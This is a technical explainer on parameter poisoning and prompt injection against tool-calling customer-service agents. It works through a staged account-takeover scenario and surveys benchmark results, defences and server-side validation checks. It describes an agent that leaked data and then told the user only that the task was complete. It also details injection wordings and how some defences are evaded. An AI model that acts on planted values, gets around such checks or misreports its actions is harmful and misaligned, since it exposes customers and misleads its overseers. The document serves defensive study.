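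### From C-1041 to C-2077

In the false-fact route, one accepted value spreads through a series of calls. Carla works on the shop's support desk and may open the records of 50,000 customers, including Ana and Ben. Ana files a ticket from her own login. In the description, she asks for a list of her recent orders and a change of email address to ana.new@example.com. She adds that the shop merged her account into C-2077 last month. Carla asks the staff assistant to handle the ticket.

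If the model relies on Ana's claim, the work might go like this:

| Step | What the agent outputs | Source of the customer number | What the server does | What reaches Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_customer(C-1041) | The ticket's typed customer field | Returns Ana's record | Nothing |
| 2 | get_customer(C-2077) | Ana's description | Returns Ben's record | Nothing |
| 3 | list_orders(C-2077) | Ana's description | Returns Ben's orders | Nothing yet |
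| 4 | A reply on the ticket that lists the orders | None needed | Sends the reply to the person who filed the ticket | Ben's orders |
| 5 | update_email(C-2077, ana.new@example.com) | Ana's description | Replaces Ben's address | The shop's future emails to Ben |

The false value enters between steps 1 and 2. The context then contains two candidates for customer_id. C-1041 appears in typed fields of both the ticket and Ana's record, while C-2077 appears only in one sentence that Ana wrote. Nothing in her record mentions a merger. Step 2 returns a record in Ben's name, and a careful model could stop here and ask Carla. But Ana's claim of a merger partly explains the different name, since a merged account might well carry the other person's name.

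After step 2, the false number looks better supported. The history now includes the agent's own call and Ben's genuine record, so C-2077 also appears in a typed field that only the shop's software can write. The model can copy the number from that field when it fills in the next call.

The server has little evidence that anything is wrong. Carla is allowed to open both records, so steps 2, 3 and 5 pass its check, and the server would receive the same requests if Ben had filed the ticket.

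Both arguments in step 5 come from Ana's description, but she is entitled to choose only her own email address, not the account it goes on. A rule blocking all values from free text would stop honest customers from changing their email addresses, while a rule allowing all such values would let this call through.

Reading Ben's orders and changing his email address put him at risk in different ways. The call to list_orders doesn't change the database, and Ana learns nothing until the reply goes out. If Carla reads the draft first and notices that the orders aren't Ana's, she can delete it before Ana sees it. In the customer chat, nobody reviews the agent's reply, so it would reach Ana immediately.

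A call to update_email does harm as soon as the server runs it. The agent's reply to Ana need not contain any of Ben's data. It might only confirm that the email address has changed, which would look normal to Carla. If the shop sends password resets to the address on file, Ana can request one and take over Ben's account. Restoring the old address won't undo whatever she did in the meantime.

The write also leaves a false value in a record that other software relies on. Ben's email field now contains Ana's email address, and the next agent to open his record will see it without any planted text nearby. Order confirmations that include Ben's home address will go to Ana. A single write can therefore give her continuing access to information she would otherwise have to extract repeatedly.

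### Where the text appears and how it is worded

In the worked example, Ana's text is in the ticket, which the agent reads before anything else. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested how much the position of injected text matters. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and tool calls, much like the shop's agent.

Rashidi wrote 20 scenarios, four in each of five groups: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, raising someone's access rights and deleting data. In each scenario, the agent could complete the user's task by calling three tools in order. Rashidi added text to the result of one tool, asking for an action that involved a target string, such as an email address, a file path or a card number. An attack counted only if the agent called an action tool, such as one that sends email or changes permissions,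 with the target string in an argument, and not if the agent merely repeated the string in its final answer.

This criterion resembles the one Wang and colleagues use, but the planted text in this experiment contained an instruction to do something in addition to the user's task. The experiment therefore measures how easily a string from a tool's result ends up in an argument, but it doesn't directly measure parameter poisoning.

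Rashidi ran each scenario once at each position with GPT-4o-mini:

| Tool result with the planted text | Trials | Agent reached it | Agent followed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate is the chance that the agent reaches the injected text multiplied by the chance that it follows the text once it gets there. Most of the drop between the first and second positions occurs because the agent had often answered the user before calling the second tool, so it never reached the text. When it did reach the text, it followed it in 12 of 18 trials at the first position and 4 of 7 at the second, which is not a clear difference. The zeros at the end are mostly due to the design, since no scenario needed a fourth or fifth tool.

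Rashidi suggests that reading genuine results first may make a model less likely to act on planted text, but calls this a hypothesis. The evidence is weak because the agent reached the text at the third position in only seven trials, and one of the two successes there came when the agent called the third tool first. Rashidi also used the number of tools the agent called to infer whether it had reached the text, which is a rough measure.

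For a customer-service agent, whether the task requires the record probably matters more than when the agent opens it. The file-leaking scenarios are the closest match, because the agent usually had to find and open a file before it could answer. In those scenarios, the attack succeeded in two of four trials at the first position and three of four at the second. An agent that can't issue a refund without opening the customer's record will reach a note in that record, whether it opens the record first or second. Limiting the agent to three, five or seven turns made almost no difference to the results.

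Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the planted action in 100 trials. When the planted text was in the first tool result, the model called no tools in nine of the 20 trials, so it never saw the text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not follow the planted instruction. Those 11 trials are a good sign for the model, but answering without a lookup as often as it did would be poor performance for a support agent.

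Rashidi also tested four styles of wording on GPT-4o-mini, always in the first result. Text that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, an urgent official order in 12, an appeal to the user's benefit in 11, and a plain request in five. Rashidi reports no statistically significant differences, but compared each style only with the official order. For the widest gap, 15 against five, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.004, which remains significant after correcting for all six possible comparisons. Although the test doesn't account for the same 20 scenarios being used with every style, wording probably mattered more for this model than Rashidi concludes.

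Two styles that Rashidi describes but did not test would suit a customer record especially well. One refers to details the agent has just retrieved, so that the planted text seems to continue the task. The other presents the instruction as structured data. For example, Ana could add a line to her note that looks like another field of the record, with a field name and a customer number.

In five of the 20 scenarios, the attack failed at every position. Rashidi observes that the planted instructions in these scenarios were remote from the user's task, such as sending an outsider a hidden copy of a thank-you email. In one scenario where the attack succeeded at two positions, the user wanted a summary of a financial report and the planted instruction was to forward that report, a much smaller step. The experiment did not deliberately vary how far the instruction was from the user's task. If the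 pattern holds, parameter poisoning should be easier than the attacks Rashidi tested, because the user has already asked for the action and the attacker needs to change only a value.

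## How often agents accept injected values, and what filters and training change

Wang and colleagues built the benchmark FactAuthBench for *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. Unlike Rashidi's experiment, it directly measures how often an agent accepts a changed value.

### Changed values in AgentDojo

FactAuthBench extends AgentDojo, a widely used test environment released by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024. AgentDojo gives an agent working tools in four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel booking service and a Slack workspace. It pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 combinations (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). The attack text goes where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, a program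 checks the state of the simulated software, for instance whether money has left the account, so no model has to judge whether the attack worked.

Wang and colleagues kept the four settings but replaced AgentDojo's usual attacks, which direct the agent to do something outside the user's task, with parameter poisoning. Each of their 144 cases pairs a clean run with an attacked run of the same user task.

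With no defence, the attacker's value reached an executed tool call in 93.06% of cases with Qwen3.6-27B (134 of 144) and 57.64% with GPT-4o (83 of 144). The Qwen model completed 130 of the user tasks without an attack and five under attack.

Neither is a current frontier model. Qwen3.6-27B is a mid-sized model that anyone can download, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Qwen3.6-27B, the newer model, did better at the ordinary tasks but worse under attack. A model that makes fuller use of what it reads may also be more likely to act on a false account number, but two models are too few to tell.

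### Five defences against foreign instructions

Wang and colleagues then added existing defences against prompt injection, using the official implementations or default settings. Five of them try to stop planted text from giving the agent orders or changing its course of action:

| Defence | Qwen3.6-27B: attacks that succeed | Qwen3.6-27B: benign utility | GPT-4o: attacks that succeed | GPT-4o: benign utility |
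|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 57.64% | 81.94% |
| Sandwiching | 72.22% | 91.67% | 52.08% | 83.33% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 92.36% | 59.72% | 84.72% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 86.81% | 43.06% | 79.17% |
| AttriGuard | 73.61% | 86.11% | 46.53% | 76.39% |
| IPIGuard | 47.92% | 70.83% | 67.36% | 81.94% |

None of the five brought the rate below 43% on either model. Ben's 40-euro refund illustrates why. Ana's ticket states as a plain fact that such refunds go to account C-1041.

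Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool results, so the model reads Ben's request last. This helps when planted text has drawn the agent towards a different task. Here the agent is still doing Ben's task, and a reminder to refund him 40 euros doesn't tell it which account number is right.

Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example with special characters between the words, and adds an instruction to the system prompt to treat marked text as data, never as instructions. This rule doesn't exclude Ana's sentence, which is data. The model also can't ignore all marked text, because it has to take Ben's order number from it.

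MELON runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but with the user's request hidden. If both runs produce the same tool call, the planted text probably caused it, because the second run didn't include Ben's request. MELON would flag an order to send money to C-1041. A false statement about where refunds go misdirects a payment only when the agent can see Ben's refund request, so the call appears only in the first run and MELON doesn't flag it.

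AttriGuard also replays the agent's work, but it changes the untrusted content and checks whether the proposed call depended on it. Ben's request leads to issue_refund with or without Ana's ticket, so comparing only the actions reveals nothing wrong. Comparing the arguments too is difficult because legitimate calls also depend on what the agent has read. For example, the agent wouldn't know the order number without the order record.

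IPIGuard has the model plan its tool calls, and how the result of one feeds the next, before it reads any untrusted content, so planted text has little chance of adding a new action. But the plan for Ben's refund already includes issue_refund, with the account number left blank for the agent to fill in from what it reads later.

The results also vary a good deal between models. IPIGuard had the lowest attack rate of the five with Qwen3.6-27B, though it reduced the ordinary work completed by about 20 percentage points. With GPT-4o, 97 attacks succeeded against IPIGuard, compared with 83 with no defence. Some of that difference may be due to chance, as Spotlighting's three extra successful attacks on GPT-4o almost certainly are. Even so, a shop couldn't safely choose a defence based on another model's results.

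Wang and colleagues designed this benchmark alongside their own defence, AuthorityFlow, so it probably suits AuthorityFlow better than its rivals. A version of MELON tuned for argument changes might do better than the default. Still, the weakness follows from how the five defences work. The three others in the comparison, CaMeL, DRIFT and AuthorityFlow, constrain the arguments themselves, and all had lower attack rates on both models.

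### Customer-service agents in 2025

Two experiments from 2025 are closer to the shop's work, though they used models that developers have since replaced. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) added attackers to τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks by Yao and colleagues. Several members of the *DoomArena* team work at ServiceNow, whose agents AppOmni tested.

In the 115 retail tasks, the product catalogue is malicious. An honest customer asks about a product, and the agent queries the catalogue, which returns text designed to obtain the customer's personal details, such as a name and postcode. The attack succeeded in 34.8% of tasks with GPT-4o and 39.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 14.8% and 18.0% of tasks respectively, the agent gave away the details and also did what the customer had asked, so the customer would have had no reason to complain.

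In the 50 airline tasks, the customer was the attacker and pressed the agent for compensation or upgrades that the rules didn't allow. These attacks succeeded 29.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 2.7% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude model was far more resistant to a pushy customer than to a poisoned catalogue. The tasks and agent design also differed between the two tests, so the type of attacker may not explain the whole gap. Still, a shop that has only tested its agent against rude or dishonest chat messages shouldn't assume that the agent will also withstand poisoned records.

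Boisvert and colleagues also tried a judge, a second model that watches the exchange and aborts the task when it detects an attack. With GPT-4o as the judge, the catalogue attack's success rate fell to 8.7% against the GPT-4o agent and 11.3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Aborting also ends the honest customer's task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 48.4% of tasks under attack without the judge and 27.2% with it. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, flagged none of the attacks, but they had set it to detect only code interpreter abuse, a category that doesn't describe these attacks well.

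The other experiment, published in June 2025, tested whether a fictitious banking agent in AgentDojo could be made to leak personal data it had seen while doing its work. Across 16 user tasks, about 20% of attacks succeeded on average, and the agents' success rate on the users' tasks fell by 15 to 50 percentage points. In a larger set of 48 tasks, the average attack success rate was about 15%. Some defences stopped every attack in the smaller set, but none of those built into AgentDojo did so in the larger one.

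Most of the models withheld passwords even when the attack otherwise worked, but they were more likely to reveal one when the attacker asked for it along with one or two less sensitive details. The most vulnerable tasks already involved extracting data or authorizing something, so the attack resembled the task. This fits what Rashidi noticed about planted instructions that were only a small step from the user's request. Both experiments measured leaks, but neither counted how often an agent acted on the wrong customer.

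### What current models resist

Developers now train their models to resist planted instructions. OpenAI generates attacks with an automated system, GPT-Red, and trains each new model to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

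That is an impressive improvement, but the training and the test used the same family of automated attackers. The result is weaker on attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Several developers' reports use this collection. Based on 1,810 of the attacks, OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

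Anthropic used a Gray Swan test in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. The passage that appears in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) puts Opus 5 at 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15. More recently, Gray Swan has launched a public tracker with results for many models, including some newer than either card. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its best and worst results for prompt injection, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds one for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table shows how often an attack succeeded within 15 attempts:

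| Model | Opus 5 system card | Astra system card | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | | 2.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% | |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | | | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | | | 94.3% |

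The columns aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two of them, at 20.0% and 27.0%, presumably because the attacks or the settings differed, so small gaps between columns mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, iAfrica reports only that Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is large enough to matter, though. A company that runs Nemotron on its own servers, perhaps to keep customer data in-house, has an agent that is much easier to mislead than that of a company paying for Gemini or Claude.

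Even the ranking of closely related models depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's indirect prompt-injection tests, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, than against Terra and Luna. In the Gray Swan test that Schneier on Security quotes, Sol was the most robust of the three.

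Filters outside the model can add protection on top of training. Anthropic measured this for browser agents, using an attacker that adapted its text over 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards hardly helped, so a shop can't conclude much from having a filter. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, which they aren't, zero in 129 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

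PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against such attacks, however, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider. Its benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company also claims that this is the only known benchmark with a success against Gemini 4 Carbon, which seems to conflict with the 2.5% in Gray Swan's tracker.

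None of these figures separately measures attacks that change a tool call's arguments. OpenAI says Gray Swan's scenarios test whether instructions in untrusted content can redirect an agent towards harmful actions, including data theft and unauthorized payments. Some of those payments may well involve a swapped recipient, but OpenAI doesn't report them separately. It has also retired an older test of search and function calling because recent models almost always passed it.

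So no published evidence shows that a model which resists 98% or 99% of planted instructions would resist Ana's claim of a merged account equally well. This kind of training teaches a model not to follow instructions in a record, but a false claim like Ana's contains no instruction. A stronger model may still be more likely to notice that C-2077 belongs to someone with a different name and ask the employee about it. Nobody seems to have run FactAuthBench on Astra or Opus 5 to find out which effect is larger.

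The closest evidence comes from a test without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, including sales and email applications, on tasks made error-prone by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Astra carried out unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 38.0%. When the models had instructions to ask the user before certain actions, the rates were 4.3% and 7.4%. If a model sometimes makes the wrong payment because two items look alike, an attacker who can write one of them could exploit that confusion.

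### Attackers who adapt

Defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks routinely fail once an attacker who knows the defence optimises an attack against it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) cites two papers on this. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences against indirect prompt injection, with success rates above 50%. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2026, extended the finding to jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its safety rules.

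Nearly all the numbers above come from attacks that were not tailored to the model or defence being tested. The Gray Swan attacks in Astra's system card date from competitions in the first months of 2026, before the model's release, and Wang and colleagues used the same 144 cases against each defence. An attacker who knew that a shop used MELON, for instance, could avoid anything resembling a command and state only false facts.

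Hofer and colleagues show how cheaply a machine can do the adapting. In their main method, one model writes a planted text, a second scores how far the agent went along with it, and the first revises the most promising versions. It needs no access to the agent's internals. Against Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, against 24.1% for a method that uses the model's internal gradients. Against GPT-5, a frontier model from 2025, it succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and Hofer and colleagues report a 30% chance of at least one success in four. (Four attempts at 5% can't add up to more than 20%, so the two figures must count attempts differently.)

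They also found that a text optimised over many different user tasks worked about as well as one written for a single known task. That helps an attacker like Ana, who can't know exactly what Carla will type. But texts tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so she would have to tune her text on the real agent or one built from the same model.

Ana gets more practice against the customer chat agent than against the staff assistant. In the chat, she sees each reply immediately and can try a new wording in her next message. With the staff assistant, she files a ticket and waits, perhaps for hours, for a reply that may not reveal why her text failed. Her tickets are also tied to her signed-in account, unlike submissions through a public web form, so a shop that looks for one customer filing 40 strange tickets about a merged account can stop her long before she finds a wording that works.

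### A low miss rate at high volume

Even a small failure rate matters when an agent handles thousands of requests. The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the shop's agents process N = 10,000 tickets a day, a share a = 0.5% of them contain a planted value, and the agent acts on a share m of those. The expected number of wrong calls per day is:

N × a × m = 10,000 × 0.005 × m = 50 × m

| Miss rate m | Wrong calls per day | Wrong calls per year |
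|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1 | about 37 |
| 2% | 1 | 365 |
| 43% | 21.5 | about 7,850 |

The first rate matches Opus 5's result for a single attempt at a planted instruction, and the last is close to the best result of the five defences on FactAuthBench. The shop would be much better off at the first rate, but it would still redirect about 37 refunds or account changes a year, and a 99.8% average doesn't help Ben if one of them lets a stranger take over his account.

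The same arithmetic applies to one determined attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − m)^n. At 0.2%, Ana would need about 350 attempts for an even chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, however. The formula gives Opus 5 a 3.0% chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts, based on its 0.2% rate for one attempt, but the measured figure is 2.0%, probably because some scenarios resist every attack while others are easy to exploit. This helps the defender a little until the attacker learns which scenarios are vulnerable.

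High volume also multiplies false alarms. In an experiment by Shaw, a judge model blocked 6% of legitimate tool calls. At one call per ticket, it would stop about 600 honest customers a day in the hypothetical shop while looking for 50 attacks. Staff who review that many false alarms every day will soon approve them without reading them.

### Tests that count the wrong thing

Shaw audited one benchmark in detail to check whether published attack rates measure what they are supposed to. The most serious fault for this subject was that the benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of the arguments. Agents often need that tool for the user's task, so an agent that ignored the attack and did its job could count as compromised. Shaw scored 258 attack runs by tool name and again by argument. The success rate was 21.7% by tool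 name and 1.2%, or three runs, by argument.

Counting calls by tool name can't measure parameter poisoning, because the correct call and the poisoned one use the same tool. Every time the agent correctly changed Ben's email address, the call would be counted as a successful attack. Counting only calls to unexpected tools would miss every successful attack. Wang and colleagues and Shaw both avoid these errors by checking whether the argument contains the attacker's value.

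A second fault was that 39 of the benchmark's 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The software inserted a text only if the description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it ran the test without the text and raised no error. Together, the two faults could make a model look dangerous or safe largely by chance. The original benchmark reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In Shaw's corrected version, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and followed it in none. Shaw cautions that this doesn't show the model is safe, because the attacks were subtle and fixed in advance.

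The benchmark also counted some failures against defences that had not caused them. If a simulated file was missing or the model couldn't produce a valid tool call, the benchmark recorded the failed task as a legitimate request that the defence had wrongly rejected. One small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten simple tool-use tasks that Shaw gave it. Such a model will have a low attack success rate because it can't do what the attacker wants either, and Shaw treats its security as unmeasurable. None of these faults were visible in the published percentages, because the benchmark had not saved a record of individual tool calls.

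Tests can also miscount blocked calls, an error that isn't among the faults in Shaw's audit. Suppose the agent outputs update_email with Ana's address and the server rejects it. A test that counts the call as a successful attack understates the value of the server's check. If it records only that no harm occurred, it hides that the model was fooled. Shaw's software stores blocked calls separately, so a tester can report both the model's mistake and the server's block. FactAuthBench counts only executed calls, which is the right choice for judging a complete system, but its defended rates don't show how often the model itself accepted the false value.

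Tests of current models also need to be much larger than they used to be. Only one of Shaw's 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra (2.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.4% to 12.1%). With only one success, the experiment couldn't show whether any of the three defences Shaw added made a difference. In that attack, the agent sent out the data and then told the user only that the requested task was complete.

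## What parameter validation catches and what it misses

In Carla's session, the agent requests update_email with C-2077 and ana.new@example.com. The shop's software receives this call and can test the arguments before changing the database, regardless of how the model chose them. Five of the six common tests let this call through.

### Six checks on one call

The simplest check covers type and format. The customer number must be the letter C, a hyphen and some digits, and the new address must look like an email address. The check rejects a sentence, a wildcard or a list of accounts in place of a single customer number, so an attacker can't make get_customer return every customer at once. C-2077 passes because it has the right format.

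Even this check is easy to get slightly wrong. Baig and colleagues found that their code for reading users' access rights accepted digits from other scripts, such as Devanagari, which Python then converted to the same numbers as ordinary digits. Two entries that an administrator would read as different could therefore give access to the same tenant. The code now accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros.

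The software can next check whether the customer exists. This catches numbers that the model has mistyped or invented, but Ana's request passes because she has named a real customer. If the tool returns different errors for unused and forbidden numbers, Ana can also use the agent to find out which numbers are in use.

A third check compares the arguments with each other. Suppose the agent calls issue_refund with C-2077 and O-5518, an order from Ana's record. The order system links O-5518 to C-1041, so the software can refuse the refund. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) applied the same idea to Kanboard, a project-management program with a known access flaw. It blocked a file request if the file didn't belong to the project named in the request.

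This check can't help with list_orders(C-2077), which has only one argument. It can't help with update_email either, because the new address doesn't belong to anyone yet. The software could refuse an address already registered to another customer, which would catch Ana if she reused her old one. The check also fails when both identifiers are Ben's, so it would accept C-2077 with O-7730 because both belong to him.

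Object-level authorization stops Ana in her own chat but not Carla, because she is allowed to open Ben's record. The check also has to cover everything else a query returns. In the hotel system that Baig and colleagues studied, bookings link to a shared guest register. In the worst relationship they audited, 15.72% of rows pointed to a record belonging to another hotel, and every such record they inspected held a name and a telephone number. Checking only the booking would not have blocked access to those details.

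The shop can also limit amounts and rates, for example by holding refunds above 100 euros for approval and allowing a session to open the records of at most 60 different customers an hour. The rate limit would stop the bulk exports in the Salesforce demonstrations long before they finished. Neither limit would block a single change of email address.

The last check compares the customer number in the call with the customer the session is about. In the chat, that is whoever has signed in. In the staff assistant, it is the customer in the ticket's typed field, which the shop's software filled in when Ana submitted the ticket from her own login. That field contains C-1041 and the call contains C-2077, so the software refuses the call, whatever Ana wrote about a merger in the description.

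The table follows a call that names C-2077 through all six checks, first in a chat where Ana has signed in and then in Carla's assistant while she works on Ana's ticket:

| Check | What it stops | Ana's chat | Carla's assistant | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and format | Sentences, wildcards, lists | Passes | Passes | Any well-formed number |
| Existence | Mistyped and invented numbers | Passes | Passes | Any real customer |
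| Consistency between arguments | One customer's order with another's number | Passes | Passes | Calls with one identifier; identifiers that all belong to the victim |
| Object-level authorization | Customers outside the principal's entitlement | Stopped | Passes | Every customer the principal may open |
| Amount and rate limits | Large payments, bulk reading | Passes | Passes | Small or single actions |
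| Agreement with the session's customer | Any other customer | Stopped | Stopped | False values for the right customer |

The agreement check can block legitimate work that involves a second account, as when a customer merges accounts or Carla compares two records in a dispute. Carla therefore needs a way to switch customers that the model can't use, such as a button in the ticket screen. The software must also set the session's customer without relying on the message text. If an agent that handles incoming email fills in the ticket's customer field from the body of the message, the check will only compare Ana's claim with itself.

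None of the six checks protects Ben when Ana's text reaches his own session and changes only new_email. A confirmation link sent to the new address doesn't help either, since Ana controls that inbox. Asking for confirmation at the old address would help, and so would checking where the new address came from.

### What the authorization check assumes

Object-level authorization fails in Carla's session even when the developers have written it correctly. Baig and colleagues trace the failure to an assumption behind parameter-mediated authorization. In this design, the server handles a request from principal p that names tenant t like this:

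response(p, t) = Rows(t) if t is in E(p), and a refusal otherwise

The rule leaves the caller to choose t. Baig and colleagues point out that this is safe only if, for a given principal, the caller's program code determines t, and an attacker who controls neither that code nor the principal's credential cannot influence it. They note that developers rarely state this condition.

This condition holds on an ordinary staff screen because fixed code puts C-1041 into the request when Carla clicks on Ana's ticket. Ana would have to alter the shop's code or steal Carla's password to make the screen request C-2077 instead. With the agent, she only has to write a convincing sentence in a ticket.

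When the condition holds, Carla receives only data that she may open and that she asked for. When it fails, the server still guarantees that she may open the data, but not that she asked for it. That is why Reachable(p) is the union of the rows of every customer in E(p), and not just those of the customer on the screen. If no two customers share rows and each has k rows on average, its size is:

|Reachable(p)| = |E(p)| × k

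Suppose the shop has two million customers with ten rows each. In every case below, the task concerns one customer:

| Principal | Customers in the entitlement | Rows an injection can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, signed in | 1 | 10 |
| Carla | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Shared service account | 2,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

A shared service account is a single login that the agent's software uses for everyone. It is convenient, but the result for Ana's chat in the table of checks may no longer hold. If the agent connects to the server as itself, the server checks C-2077 against the agent's entitlement instead of Ana's and returns Ben's record. The check works in the customer chat only if the software passes Ana's verified identity to the server with each call.

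These totals are upper limits, since no single call returns them. A rate limit determines how quickly an attacker could approach them. At 60 customers an hour, going through Carla's 50,000 would take about 104 eight-hour shifts, although an attacker who is after only Ben needs just one call.

Baig and colleagues' security goal has the same boundary. It requires every returned row to belong to some tenant the principal may access, and they say this leaves the choice of tenant within a session to other controls. When models in their experiment requested a different tenant within the entitlement, a correctly written check let every request through. The mistake is also hard to find afterwards, because their audit log records which tables a query touched but not the conditions it applied, so a query for the wrong permitted tenant looks the same as a correct one. A shop could easily fix this by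 logging the ticket's customer next to the customer in the call and searching for rows where the two differ.

### Letting the model decide

The model processes the whole ticket, including information the server's check doesn't use, so it might detect that nothing in Ana's record supports her story about a merger. Developers may therefore want to rely on the model to refuse improper requests, either by putting the rule in its instructions or by training it.

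The system prompt of Quarkslab's medical chatbot limited the model to the signed-in patient, but hidden text in a web page got around that rule. The prompt, as Quarkslab printed it, doesn't include the patient's number, so the model may not have had the information it needed to apply the rule. The tool's code could read the number from the session.

Quarkslab published two repairs. The first makes the tool compare the requested patient number with the login. The second removes the patient number from the tool's parameters, so the tool always uses the number from the session. The first has one small advantage, because refused calls can be logged and a run of refusals is a useful sign of an attack.

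Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, measured how reliably models apply access rules when they do have the facts. They defined four roles for each of 233 public test databases. The broadest role had full access, and the narrowest had access to only a few harmless tables. A model received the access rules, the user's identity and a question, and had to write the database query if the rules allowed it or refuse if they didn't. They compared a single model that did both jobs, a pair in which the second model checked the first one's query, and small models they had trained on such decisions.

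Having a second model check the query generally helped, but all three approaches did worse as the rules grew longer. The table gives the reported rates of wrongly permitted queries on one set of databases:

| Approach | Short rules (about 2,700 characters) | Medium (about 8,000) | Long (about 22,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, deciding alone | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, checked by a second copy | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
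| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with the other results. On the long rules, Klisura and colleagues also report a recall of 0.974 for the GPT-4o-mini pair. If that means the pair refused 97.4% of forbidden queries, it can't have let a third of them through. The numbers for both GPT-4o-mini setups are consistent if precision and recall refer to permitted queries and the error rates are shares of all queries. In that case, the pair would have permitted about half of the forbidden queries under the long rules. The trained model's numbers don't fit either reading, so the exact rates are less reliable than the general decline.

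Some of the mistakes would be dangerous whatever their exact rates. Mistral 7B sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the query anyway. Software that extracts and runs queries from the model's output would ignore the refusal. Other answers respected the limits on tables but included a column the user was not allowed to read.

The models in this experiment were all small or are now old, and a current frontier model would probably do much better. But the test involved no attacker, and its rules were clear and complete. A plain list of the 50,000 customers that Carla may open would run to several hundred thousand characters, far longer than anything in the test. The strongest objection to relying on a model for this check is that Klisura and colleagues graded the answers with an ordinary program, which compared each query's tables and columns with the role's permissions. A company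 that can write such a program can run it before every query instead of using a model.

### Training the model to check permissions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, make the best case for training the model to check permissions itself. They argue that external filters are too separate from the model's reasoning to cope with changing permissions. In their method, software adds permission labels for the user and the tools to the system prompt and labels any retrieved documents. The model learns to write out, before it answers, which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. If they don't match, it refuses the request.

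They tested this on three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On tasks that involved calling phone functions, the trained models were right in 94.5% to 96.1% of permitted cases, within a percentage point of models given ordinary training on the same tasks. They refused nearly all requests from users without the right permissions. The tests also included several attacks meant to persuade the models to answer questions about dangerous knowledge. When the user had the wrong permission, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time. When the user had no permissions, attacks on the smallest model succeeded up to 9.1% of the time.

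This is a reasonable approach for knowledge that a model absorbed in training, because no server controls access to what the model has memorised and there is nowhere else to put the check. But Ben's record is in a database, where the server can refuse to return it.

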